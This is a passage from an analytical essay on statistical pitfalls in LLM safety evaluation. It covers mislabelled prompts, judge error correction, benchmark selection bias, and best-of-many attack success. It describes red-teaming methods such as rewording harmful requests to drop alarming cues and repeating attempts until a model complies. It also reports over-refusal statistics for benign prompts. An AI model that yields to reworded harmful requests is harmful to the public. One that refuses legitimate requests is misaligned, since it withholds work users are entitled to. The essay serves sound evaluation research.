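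The estimated harmful compliance rate depends on how the evaluator treats the mislabeled prompts. Counting every answer as compliance gives 974 out of 1,770, or 55%. A judge who counts only answers that contain harmful help would find 280, or 16%. If an expert also removed the benign prompts from the denominator, the rate would be 280 out of 925, or 30%. None of these methods recovers the true rate of 45.5%, because the set is missing 70% of the subtly harmful prompts.

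Among the prompts labeled benign, the measured over-refusal rate is 1.10%, but the true rate is 0.81%. About 41% of the refusals in this set are correct refusals of harmful requests that were mislabeled. The set also contains 630 of the model's 910 harmful completions, which an evaluator will miss if they use it only to count refusals.

Label errors can also make an improved model look worse. If the developer stopped the model from refusing benign prompts that sound alarming, the share of prompts labeled harmful that it answers would rise from 55% to 64%, although it would answer no additional harmful prompts. If the developer instead taught it to refuse every subtly harmful prompt, its measured over-refusal rate would rise from 1.10% to 1.75%, although it would refuse no additional benign prompts.

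Correcting refusal rates algebraically for a known number of wrong labels can make the estimates worse. Let *h* be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and *b* the rate on benign ones. The labeled-harmful set gives 0.523*h* + 0.477*b* = 0.450, and the labeled-benign set gives 0.0109*h* + 0.9891*b* = 0.0110. The solution puts harmful compliance at 14% and over-refusal at 0.17%, both further from the truth than the uncorrected figures. The equations assume that the model refuses mislabeled harmful prompts as often as correctly labeled ones, but annotators and the model tend to miss the same prompts. Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, and the remedy is again an expert review of a random sample.

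### What audits of real labels have found

The benchmark by Chu and colleagues contains 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of five large technology companies. One of the prompts asks for dating-app tips. Chouldechova and colleagues were suspicious of the benchmark's baseline success rates, the share of prompts that succeed in a single attempt with no attack applied. These ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including adult content. Rates this high meant that either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless.

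They then compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as writing campaign emails for different demographic groups, without giving it enough detail to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If borderline prompts don't count, at most one prompt in ten could have produced a violation. This detailed review covers only one category, so it doesn't give an error rate for all 160 prompts.

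Classifiers make different mistakes. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two toxicity classifiers on the user messages in their collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of messages and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%. The two tools agree on 93% of messages, but mostly because neither flags ordinary messages. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, works out to only about 0.49.

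Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. An evaluator who kept only messages flagged by both tools would therefore discard nearly two thirds of the flagged messages, most of them correctly flagged. This would lower the estimated prevalence of toxicity by a factor of 2.8 and change any estimate of harmful completions per 100,000 prompts. Toxicity is also a poor substitute for harmfulness as defined here. Moderation classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, and a polite request for a nerve agent recipe might not count as toxic.

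### Disagreement among annotators

Some disagreement among raters comes from carelessness, but some is systematic. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). To create the prompts, they had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 existing prompts, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, then selected 150, favoring the middle of the range. Raters disagreed most about prompts of medium to high harm. One such prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

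Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings on average, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These effects were modest. Because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause disagreement, the study doesn't show how common disagreement is in ordinary traffic.

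A small average effect can hide a large difference on a particular item. In one example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user mentions a "lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. At those rates, a majority of three randomly chosen White raters would call it unsafe about 30% of the time, compared with 78% for three Black raters. The groups are small and the researchers picked the example to illustrate their point, but it shows how the choice of annotators can determine a label.

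*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined the rules behind the labels by fitting models to labels from different demographic groups and comparing the rules the models learned. Some groups differed over whether a chatbot should respond to misinformation by refusing, gently redirecting the user or giving practical advice. Other apparent differences were only different ways of describing decisions on which the groups agreed. The researchers do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences.

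### Why a majority vote is a filter

When annotators disagree about a prompt, evaluators often take the majority vote and sometimes discard the prompt. Both rules make the harmful set cleaner by removing difficult prompts. Suppose three annotators independently label the population in the worked example, each with the error rates given above.

| Rule for the label "harmful" | Prompts labeled harmful | Share truly harmful | Compliance on the truly harmful ones |
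|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1,770 | 52% | 30% |
| At least two of three | 1,289 | 64% | 25% |
| All three | 516 | 91% | 7% |

Each stricter rule makes the set purer but moves the compliance rate further from the true 45.5%. A unanimous vote keeps 86% of the plainly harmful prompts but fewer than 3% of the subtly harmful ones. The effect would be smaller if some subtle prompts were obvious to nearly all annotators and others to almost none, since votes would then change fewer labels. Still, an evaluator can't treat high agreement among annotators as evidence that the set represents harmful traffic. Li and colleagues similarly argue that safety datasets contain too many clear cases and too few ambiguous ones, where systems are most likely to fail.

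They argue that disagreement is information about people's values and that averaging discards it. In one test, GPT-4.1 predicted people's ratings of 50 new prompts after seeing ratings of 100 other prompts. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100 when it used a person's own ratings to predict that person's new ones, and about 25 when it worked with the panel's averages. A developer who wants to know which users will find a response unacceptable would lose useful information by storing only the majority label.

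The case for using one stated policy is that a refusal rate needs a definite numerator and denominator. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that without a precise success criterion, it makes no sense to ask how accurate a judge is. Annotators who receive no policy have to supply their own, and the choice matters a great deal. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave language-model judges strict and lenient versions of a policy and asked them to assess records of AI agents' actions. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. (They deliberately oversampled ambiguous records, so the changes would probably be less frequent on a representative set.)

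A judge can still apply a written policy inconsistently. Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the same judge was given the same prompt again. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess, although 59% of its verdicts changed between the strict and lenient policies.

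For a compliance rate, the argument for a stated policy is stronger, because without one nobody can say what the rate measures. An evaluator can still preserve the disagreement by publishing the individual votes and calculating the rate under both a strict and a lenient policy. If the two rates are far apart, the result depends on how strict the policy is. Experts can help resolve a different kind of disagreement, between annotators who are applying the *same* policy.

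### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even with perfect harm labels, the judge may misclassify responses. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of truly harmful completions that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of all other responses that it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 0.50 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the first system scores 0.60 and the second 0.46. Those figures imply a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Equal accuracy does not make the scores comparable, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more harm on the second.

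The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In an attack study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Judges still disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, found differences of about 30% in attack success between two newer judges on the same models.

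If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, which both equal 0.50. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates their error rates from a calibration set of responses that people have also labeled.

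The direction of the error depends on both the judge and the true rate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated system of three evaluators with 600 human labels and found an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 76.4%. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defense for audio-language models, used a judge that wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones, giving an FPR of 13.7% and a TPR of 98.4%. Applying the formula to both gives:

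| True rate | Measured with the *AI Security Leaderboard* evaluators | Measured with the *SARSteer* judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 39.4% | 56.0% |

If a model rarely complies with harmful requests, nearly all the measured compliance may be false positives. A small reduction in the false positive rate then improves the estimate much more than a large increase in the true positive rate. False negatives matter more when the model often complies.

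### When the correction fails

A corrected rate can be very imprecise when it relies on too few calibration labels. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate from only 32 uninfected people. Someone evaluating a model with a low compliance rate will likewise need many human labels on responses that are not harmful.

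The correction can also produce impossible values. If the *AI Security Leaderboard* evaluators flagged 1% of a model's responses, the formula would give a compliance rate of about −1.8%. Edwards and colleagues explain that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the data. Replacing a negative result with zero would hide that problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of deployed agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the formula cannot return a positive number, whatever the judge's true sensitivity.

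To calibrate a judge, evaluators often ask people to check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, which distorts the judge's measured error rates. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and that 90% of the flagged responses and 5% of the others are truly harmful. The true rate of harmful responses is 13.5%, the TPR is 67% and the FPR is 1.2%. But in a sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses, the apparent TPR is 95% and the apparent FPR is 9.5%. Putting those values into the formula gives an estimated true rate of 0.6%.

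As with prompts sampled by refusal, the remedy is to weight the share of harmful responses under each verdict by how common that verdict is, which gives 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%. The error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard* need similar weighting before anyone applies them to a full set of responses, because for two models the researchers drew 400 of the responses to balance the evaluators' verdicts.

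The human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has a stricter filter. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses, all of which a judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged. People considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance. These results are worrying, but they come from responses that StrongREJECT had often misjudged, and judges would probably do better on a random sample that included plain refusals. The researchers multiply the attack success rate by the share of flags that are correct, which removes false alarms but cannot add the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed.

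If an attacker tries many times to achieve each goal and the evaluator counts any flagged response as a success, false positives accumulate. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless responses, assuming independent errors. Evaluators need the judge's error rate for the whole series of attempts, because the rate for single responses can be badly misleading.

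A judge's error rates can differ between groups of prompts. The *AI Security Leaderboard* evaluators missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. In the worked population, suppose a judge makes no false alarms and detects 95% of harmful completions on plain prompts but 60% on subtle ones. It would find about 550 of the 910 harmful completions. An evaluator who had calibrated the judge only on plain prompts would divide that count by 0.95 and estimate 578, a compliance rate of 29% when the true rate is 45.5%. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group when the rates differ.

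**Error rates shared between models.** Measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for every model saves on expensive human labels, but it can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on multiple subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw scores with Mistral Large as the judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

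The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures judge quality as J = TPR − FPR, which was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error. An alternative estimator, PPI++, starts from the average human label for each model and uses the judge only to adjust it. Its estimate had the right direction but put Gemma 15 points ahead, and its interval excluded the true difference. When J is low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for a more favorable estimator.

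Checking that J is the same for both models is useful but not enough. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is 0.60 for both models, but correcting both with the judge's average error rates would give scores of 0.62 and 0.38 and widen a false gap from 14 points to 23. Evaluators therefore need to report TPR and FPR separately for each model.

Using several judges or easier test cases doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviors on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. The researchers also released a set of 41 behaviors that are easier to judge, on which average judge accuracy rises from under 60% to 70%. Verdicts on that set should be more reliable, but because its behaviors were chosen for how easily a judge can assess the responses, a model may comply with them at a different rate than with the behaviors left out.

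## Reading compliance and attack success on prompts labelled harmful

Even with correct harm labels and a perfect judge, a compliance rate depends on which harmful prompts the evaluator tested. Many published rates come from prompts with an openly stated purpose, which tend to be the easiest to refuse. Medical researchers have measured how recruiting study subjects in a similar way affects a test's apparent accuracy.

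### What the choice of patients does to a medical test

Doctors define many diseases by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose level of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes. A test measures that level imperfectly, so most of its mistakes involve people close to the cutoff, and a study that includes few such people will find few mistakes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives this explanation for the spectrum effect, which Ransohoff and Feinstein first described in 1978. A pregnancy test, for example, would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because most women at the clinic are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, while the community includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

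Knowing the prevalence of the disease doesn't solve the problem. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor reads two reports on a test for bacterial infection. One compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopedic clinic, and gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The other covers the general population and gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. Suppose the doctor knows that 10% of the practice's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection. A positive result would then be right 78% of the time according to the hospital figures, but only 50% of the time according to the population figures.

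The best-known measurement of the effect comes from Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*. They examined 184 studies of 218 tests and compared the odds ratios between test result and disease. In studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, the odds ratio was 3.0 times as high as in studies that did not (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% has an odds ratio of 16, and tripling it to 48 would make both appear to be 87%.

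Later reviews found effects of very different sizes, so the size of the bias is harder to predict than its direction. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies that didn't recruit patients consecutively overstated accuracy by about 50%. They also cite a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, which found accuracy 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. By contrast, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies and found little change after dropping the four that had recruited separate control groups. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

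### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) separates two consequences of a changing mix of patients. A spectrum effect is a difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups. It becomes a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, which are used to update the odds of disease after a test. A positive result multiplies the odds by the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and a negative result multiplies them by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

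They illustrated the distinction with cervical smear tests from 1,781 women, who all also had a more thorough examination. Some had come for routine screening, and others had been referred after an abnormal smear.

| Setting | Share with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
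| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |

Using the likelihood ratio from screening, a woman who tests positive at a routine visit has about a 41% chance of disease. Using the referral clinic's ratio, the estimate would be 12%. Part of the gap arose because the people reading the slides normally knew the patient's history. When pathologists read the same slides without that information, error rates in the two settings were more similar, and setting no longer had an independent effect on the likelihood ratios.

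Age affected sensitivity and specificity in the normal readings but had no detectable independent effect on the likelihood ratios, so Elie and Coste class it as a spectrum effect without bias. The distinction is one of degree, because the two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so any change in sensitivity or specificity must change at least one of the ratios. In practice, the change matters if it is large enough to affect a decision.

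The positive likelihood ratio of a refusal is 68 in the worked population but 4.9 in the curated set from the first section, so someone who used the curated figure would place far too little trust in a refusal as a sign of harm. The curated negative likelihood ratio would lead them to place too much trust in an answer as a sign that a prompt is harmless. An answer cuts the odds that the prompt was harmful by a factor of 40 in the curated set, but only roughly halves them in the population. A moderator who skipped answered prompts because of the curated figures would miss nearly half of the harmful traffic.

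The harmful compliance rate depends only on sensitivity, so a spectrum effect is enough to make it wrong, even if the likelihood ratios stay the same.

### Benchmarks that state the harm openly

AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024) are two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, and researchers have built several later benchmarks from them. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted the most frequent words and phrases in both. Many were openly incriminating, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", which makes these prompts clear-cut cases of harmful requests.

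The phrase count shows that the two sets contain many prompts of one easily recognised kind. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way, but a count of phrases in a benchmark can't establish that. It would require data on what attackers type, and some people who want harmful help surely ask for it bluntly.

AdvBench and HarmBench also contain near-copies. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts closely match another prompt in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% in its math sample. Repetition gives some requests extra weight and makes the results look more precise than they are. If 520 prompts carry only as much information as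 260 independent ones, the confidence interval should be about 1.4 times as wide.

The intervals are already wide for many studies. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common attack datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Researchers often test only a subset, sometimes just 40 or 50 prompts, because of cost or because they want harder examples, and many don't document how they chose it. A paper can therefore report an "AdvBench" result for a subset whose mix of easy and hard prompts other researchers can't reconstruct. The confidence interval doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it assumes new prompts would come from the same source as the old ones.

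Several experiments suggest that explicit wording affects the measured rate. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) found that refusal in eight open models depends partly on which words a prompt contains. Golchin and Wetter found that rewording benchmark prompts to remove alarming cues raised measured compliance in all ten models they tested. The reworded prompts are also a selected set, so there is no reason to assume that their higher compliance rate matches the rate in real traffic.

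*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) suggests instead that refusal depends mainly on harm. The model refused 100% of AdvBench prompts, both those that contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms and those that didn't. Wording made a large difference only for harmless prompts, where the model refused 59% of those that sounded alarming and 8% of ordinary ones. But alarming words can't raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, and the study did detect a small effect of keywords on harmful prompts when refusal was lower. An AdvBench prompt without a listed word may also still be a blunt request. The result is good evidence that models do more than match keywords, but it doesn't show how they treat harmful requests that sound innocent.

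### Separating how a prompt sounds from what it would cause

An evaluator studying such requests needs prompts in which alarming wording and harmful outcomes vary separately. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan et al., 2025) introduces CB-Bench, a benchmark built for this purpose, with 150 groups of four prompts spread evenly over 15 topics such as lockpicking, gene editing and anonymous payments. Each prompt consists of a background sentence and a question. Two prompts in a group ask the same harmful question, one after a background that suggests bad intent and the other after a background that gives a legitimate reason. The other two do the same with a harmless question on the same topic, often about the law. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

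They tested 12 open models and reported two paired rates instead of a separate refusal rate for each combination of question (harmful or harmless) and version (mild or alarming). For harmful questions, the rate is the share of mild versions that the model answered, among groups where it refused the alarming version. For harmless questions, it is the share of alarming versions that the model refused, among groups where it answered the mild one.

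| Model | Harmful question: answered when mild, after refusing when alarming | Harmless question: refused when alarming, after answering when mild |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 18% | 57% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 27% |
| QwQ-32B | 65% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68% | 9% |
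| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84% | 9% |

Every model answered at least a sixth of the harmful questions it had refused in their alarming form, and half of the models answered most of them. A benchmark containing only the alarming versions would have counted all of these questions as refusals.

However, the paired rates also reflect how readily the model answers in general, so they don't isolate the effect of wording. A model that refused 80% of harmful prompts at random would answer 20% of the mild versions after refusing the alarming ones. The lower half of the range could arise that way. Ruling this out requires data on the opposite kind of pair, in which the model answered the alarming version and refused the mild one, or the refusal rate in each cell. For instance, if Gemma-3-12B refused 90% of the alarming harmful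 prompts, its compliance rate would be 10% on those prompts and between 62% and 72% on the mild ones, and wording would clearly matter. The rates for harmless questions are harder to explain as chance, since a model that ignored wording would have to refuse up to 65% of harmless questions at random.

Wu and colleagues treat both versions of a harmful question as equally harmful because the answer would be the same. But a developer might reasonably have a policy of giving more detail to someone who states a professional reason, which would make some of the answers in the first column correct. The objection to such a policy is that the model can't check the reason, and anyone can type one. Evaluators who use CB-Bench have to decide which policy they are testing before they can call these answers failures.

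The models that did well on one column generally did badly on the other. Training had a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples that reason about real-world consequences, the rate for harmful questions fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, but the rate for harmless ones rose from 26.0% to 53.2%. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be a greater readiness to refuse anything suspicious. (GPT-4o, the judge, matched the human annotators' refusal verdicts on 79% of a sample of 100 responses, so small differences between models mean little.)

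CB-Bench has equal numbers of prompts in all four cells, which is almost certainly not true of real traffic. The benchmark can show that a model treats mild and alarming requests differently, but how much that difference affects a population rate depends on how common each kind of request is.

### How a plain test set can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models for the worked population, which has 500 plainly harmful prompts and 1,500 subtly harmful ones.

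| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, plainly harmful | 99% | 95% |
| Refusal rate, subtly harmful | 20% | 60% |
| Harmful prompts refused, out of 2,000 | 795 | 1,375 |
| Refusal rate, all harmful prompts | 40% | 69% |

On a benchmark of plain prompts, A complies with 1% and B with 5%, so A looks five times as safe. In the population, however, A produces 1,205 harmful completions and B produces 625. Collecting more plain prompts would make the developer more confident in wrongly choosing A. With 500 plain prompts, the 95% interval for the difference in compliance is about 2 to 6 percentage points, which most readers would accept as clear evidence that A is safer.

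The developer doesn't need to know the exact mix of harmful traffic to choose correctly. Let *w* be the share of harmful prompts that are subtle. A's advantage on plain prompts is 4 points and B's on subtle ones is 40, so the two models are equally safe when 4(1 − *w*) = 40*w*, or *w* = 1/11. B is safer if more than about 9% of harmful prompts are subtle. Even a small expert-reviewed sample of traffic could show whether the share is above that threshold, although it would give only a rough estimate of either model's compliance rate. If one model refuses more often in *every* stratum, it also refuses more often on any mix of those strata, so the developer needs no traffic data to choose.

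This comparison counts each harmful completion equally. A nerve agent recipe could do far more damage than advice on reading someone's messages, and the plain set might contain most of the worst requests. A gives harmful help on 5 plain prompts and 1,200 subtle ones, while B does so on 25 and 600. A would be the better choice if the average plain completion did more than 30 times as much damage as the average subtle one. Deciding whether it does requires judging the consequences of the completions, which neither refusal rate measures.

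### One attempt or several hundred

Attack success rates are also ambiguous because researchers may allow many attempts at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The same model and prompts can therefore have a one-shot rate of 1% and a best-of-392 rate of 98%.

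In a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. They counted their method as successful on a prompt if the best-scoring of 392 responses succeeded, but they generated only one response per prompt for the established method, so the gap doesn't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues ran the unmodified prompts from another study 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, with settings that made responses more varied, and this succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack methods in the study that supplied the prompts had scored 88%, although with a different judge.

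A best-of-many rate depends on how the chance of success varies between prompts, so it can't be calculated from a one-shot rate alone. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt at a given prompt succeeds. The one-shot rate is the average of *p* over prompts, while the best-of-*K* rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. Running each plain prompt once can't show whether Model A's 1% compliance comes from always answering one prompt in a hundred and never answering the rest, or from a 1% chance of answering each prompt on every attempt. With 392 attempts per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one success would still be 1% in the first case but 98% in the second.

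In Chouldechova and colleagues' own experiments, the one-shot success rate stayed near 20% over most response settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made responses more random. Many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more prompts had at least a small chance of succeeding.

The appropriate rate depends on the threat. A one-shot rate suits ordinary users who ask once, and a best-of-many rate suits an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a useful answer. A published figure needs to come with the number of attempts. A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, so a high best-of-many rate needs particularly careful checking.

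### The case for extreme prompts

Someone testing a model against attackers may not want a representative sample of prompts. Attackers choose requests that serve their purpose, and a dangerous request might not appear even once in a month of traffic. Weighting prompts by how often users send them would then give that request no weight.

Beyer and colleagues give another reason to use unmistakably harmful content. Developers have different policies, so a borderline prompt may penalize a model for doing what its developer intended. Requests that nearly all developers forbid allow a fair comparison of how hard it is to make each model depart from its intended behavior. Beyer and colleagues criticize AdvBench on this basis for including drug-related questions that are illegal only in some places.

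Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish attacks used for measurement from attacks used as existence proofs. A single response containing a working weapon recipe proves that the model can produce one, no matter how the tester found the prompt, so the tester doesn't need to define a target population or sampling probabilities. Failing to find such a response proves much less, since the tester may not have tried the right request.

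These arguments support using prompts about extreme harms, but not necessarily prompts that are easy to recognise. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench are often both, stating an extremely harmful goal in plain words. An attacker who can choose the wording would avoid the plain requests that model A refuses 99% of the time. In the stratum more favourable to the attacker, one attempt succeeds 80% of the time with A and 40% with B. The plain benchmark therefore fails to measure both the worst case and the average, and it ranks the models in the wrong order for both. Beyer and colleagues themselves call for datasets closer to real threats and conversations, with more varied length, style and language.

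Plain prompts are still useful as a minimum test. If a model refuses them more readily than other harmful requests, its compliance rate on them is a lower limit for its rate on all harmful traffic. A 30% compliance rate on plain prompts would be alarming, because anyone could get harmful help without skill or persistence. But a 1% rate is compatible with almost any rate on all harmful traffic, including A's 60%.

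A better average also doesn't guarantee protection from a persistent attacker. If every subtle prompt had the same 40% chance of success with model B on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.4% of the time. B would produce about half as many harmful completions as A in ordinary traffic, but it would be hardly any better than A at stopping someone willing to ask ten times.

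## Reading over-refusal on prompts labelled benign

Benign test prompts tend to be harder for a model than the traffic they represent, because evaluators look for harmless prompts that a model is likely to mistake for harmful ones. In the worked example, selecting such prompts raised the measured over-refusal rate from 0.81% to 20%. The search also brings in some prompts that are not harmless, and when a model rarely refuses benign prompts, a few mislabelled ones can account for most of its refusals on the test set.

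### How OR-Bench selects its prompts

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 80,000 benign prompts in ten categories such as privacy, violence and self-harm, with a "hard" subset of about 1,000 and a separate set of about 600 harmful prompts. All the prompts are synthetic. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful "seed" prompts per category, then rewrote each seed as five prompts meant to be safe but likely to trigger a refusal. In one example used to guide the rewriting, "How can I break into a house?" becomes a request from someone who has lost their keys.

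Some rewritten prompts were still harmful, so three moderator models (GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) labelled each one by majority vote. The moderators sometimes flagged harmless questions because of words like "illegal", so Mistral-7B, which has little safety training, answered each flagged prompt. If the moderators labelled the answer safe, the prompt went into the benign set.

| Stage | What decides inclusion | Likely effect on the over-refusal rate |
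|---|---|---|
| Harmful seeds | A request for prompts that models will reject | Unknown, since the seeds have no link to real traffic |
| Rewriting | A request for safe prompts that trigger refusals | Raises it |
| Majority vote | The verdicts of three models, all of them also tested | Lowers it for those three |
| Second chance | Whether another model's answer looks safe | Raises it if harmful prompts get in |
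| Hard subset | Refusal by at least three large models | Raises it sharply, most of all for those models |

OR-Bench's prompts were not drawn from an existing population, so they have no sampling probabilities. Converting an OR-Bench score into a refusal rate for a chatbot's traffic therefore requires outside data.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the vote may favor the three moderators. They argue that any bias should be small, because other research finds that a model's ability to judge is distinct from its safety training. Their results offer some support. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% of the hard subset despite having voted on it, and GPT-4-turbo refused 12.7%, close to the 12.1% for an earlier GPT-4 version that had no vote. But models from one developer may share blind spots, so the earlier version may have benefited from the vote too. Gemini's rate is also hard to interpret, because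 its own refusals helped select the hard subset. In their appendix, the researchers concede that the moderators' scores may not reflect their true performance. Scoring each moderator on a set rebuilt without its vote would test for this bias directly.

The choice of moderators probably matters more for models not used as moderators. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a moderator because it called many prompts harmful that the others considered safe. It agreed with Llama-3-70B on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, whereas GPT-4 agreed with each of them on more than 80%. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset. Some of those refusals may be mistakes by any standard, but others reflect a stricter policy than the moderators applied.

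### When a few harmful prompts dominate the refusals

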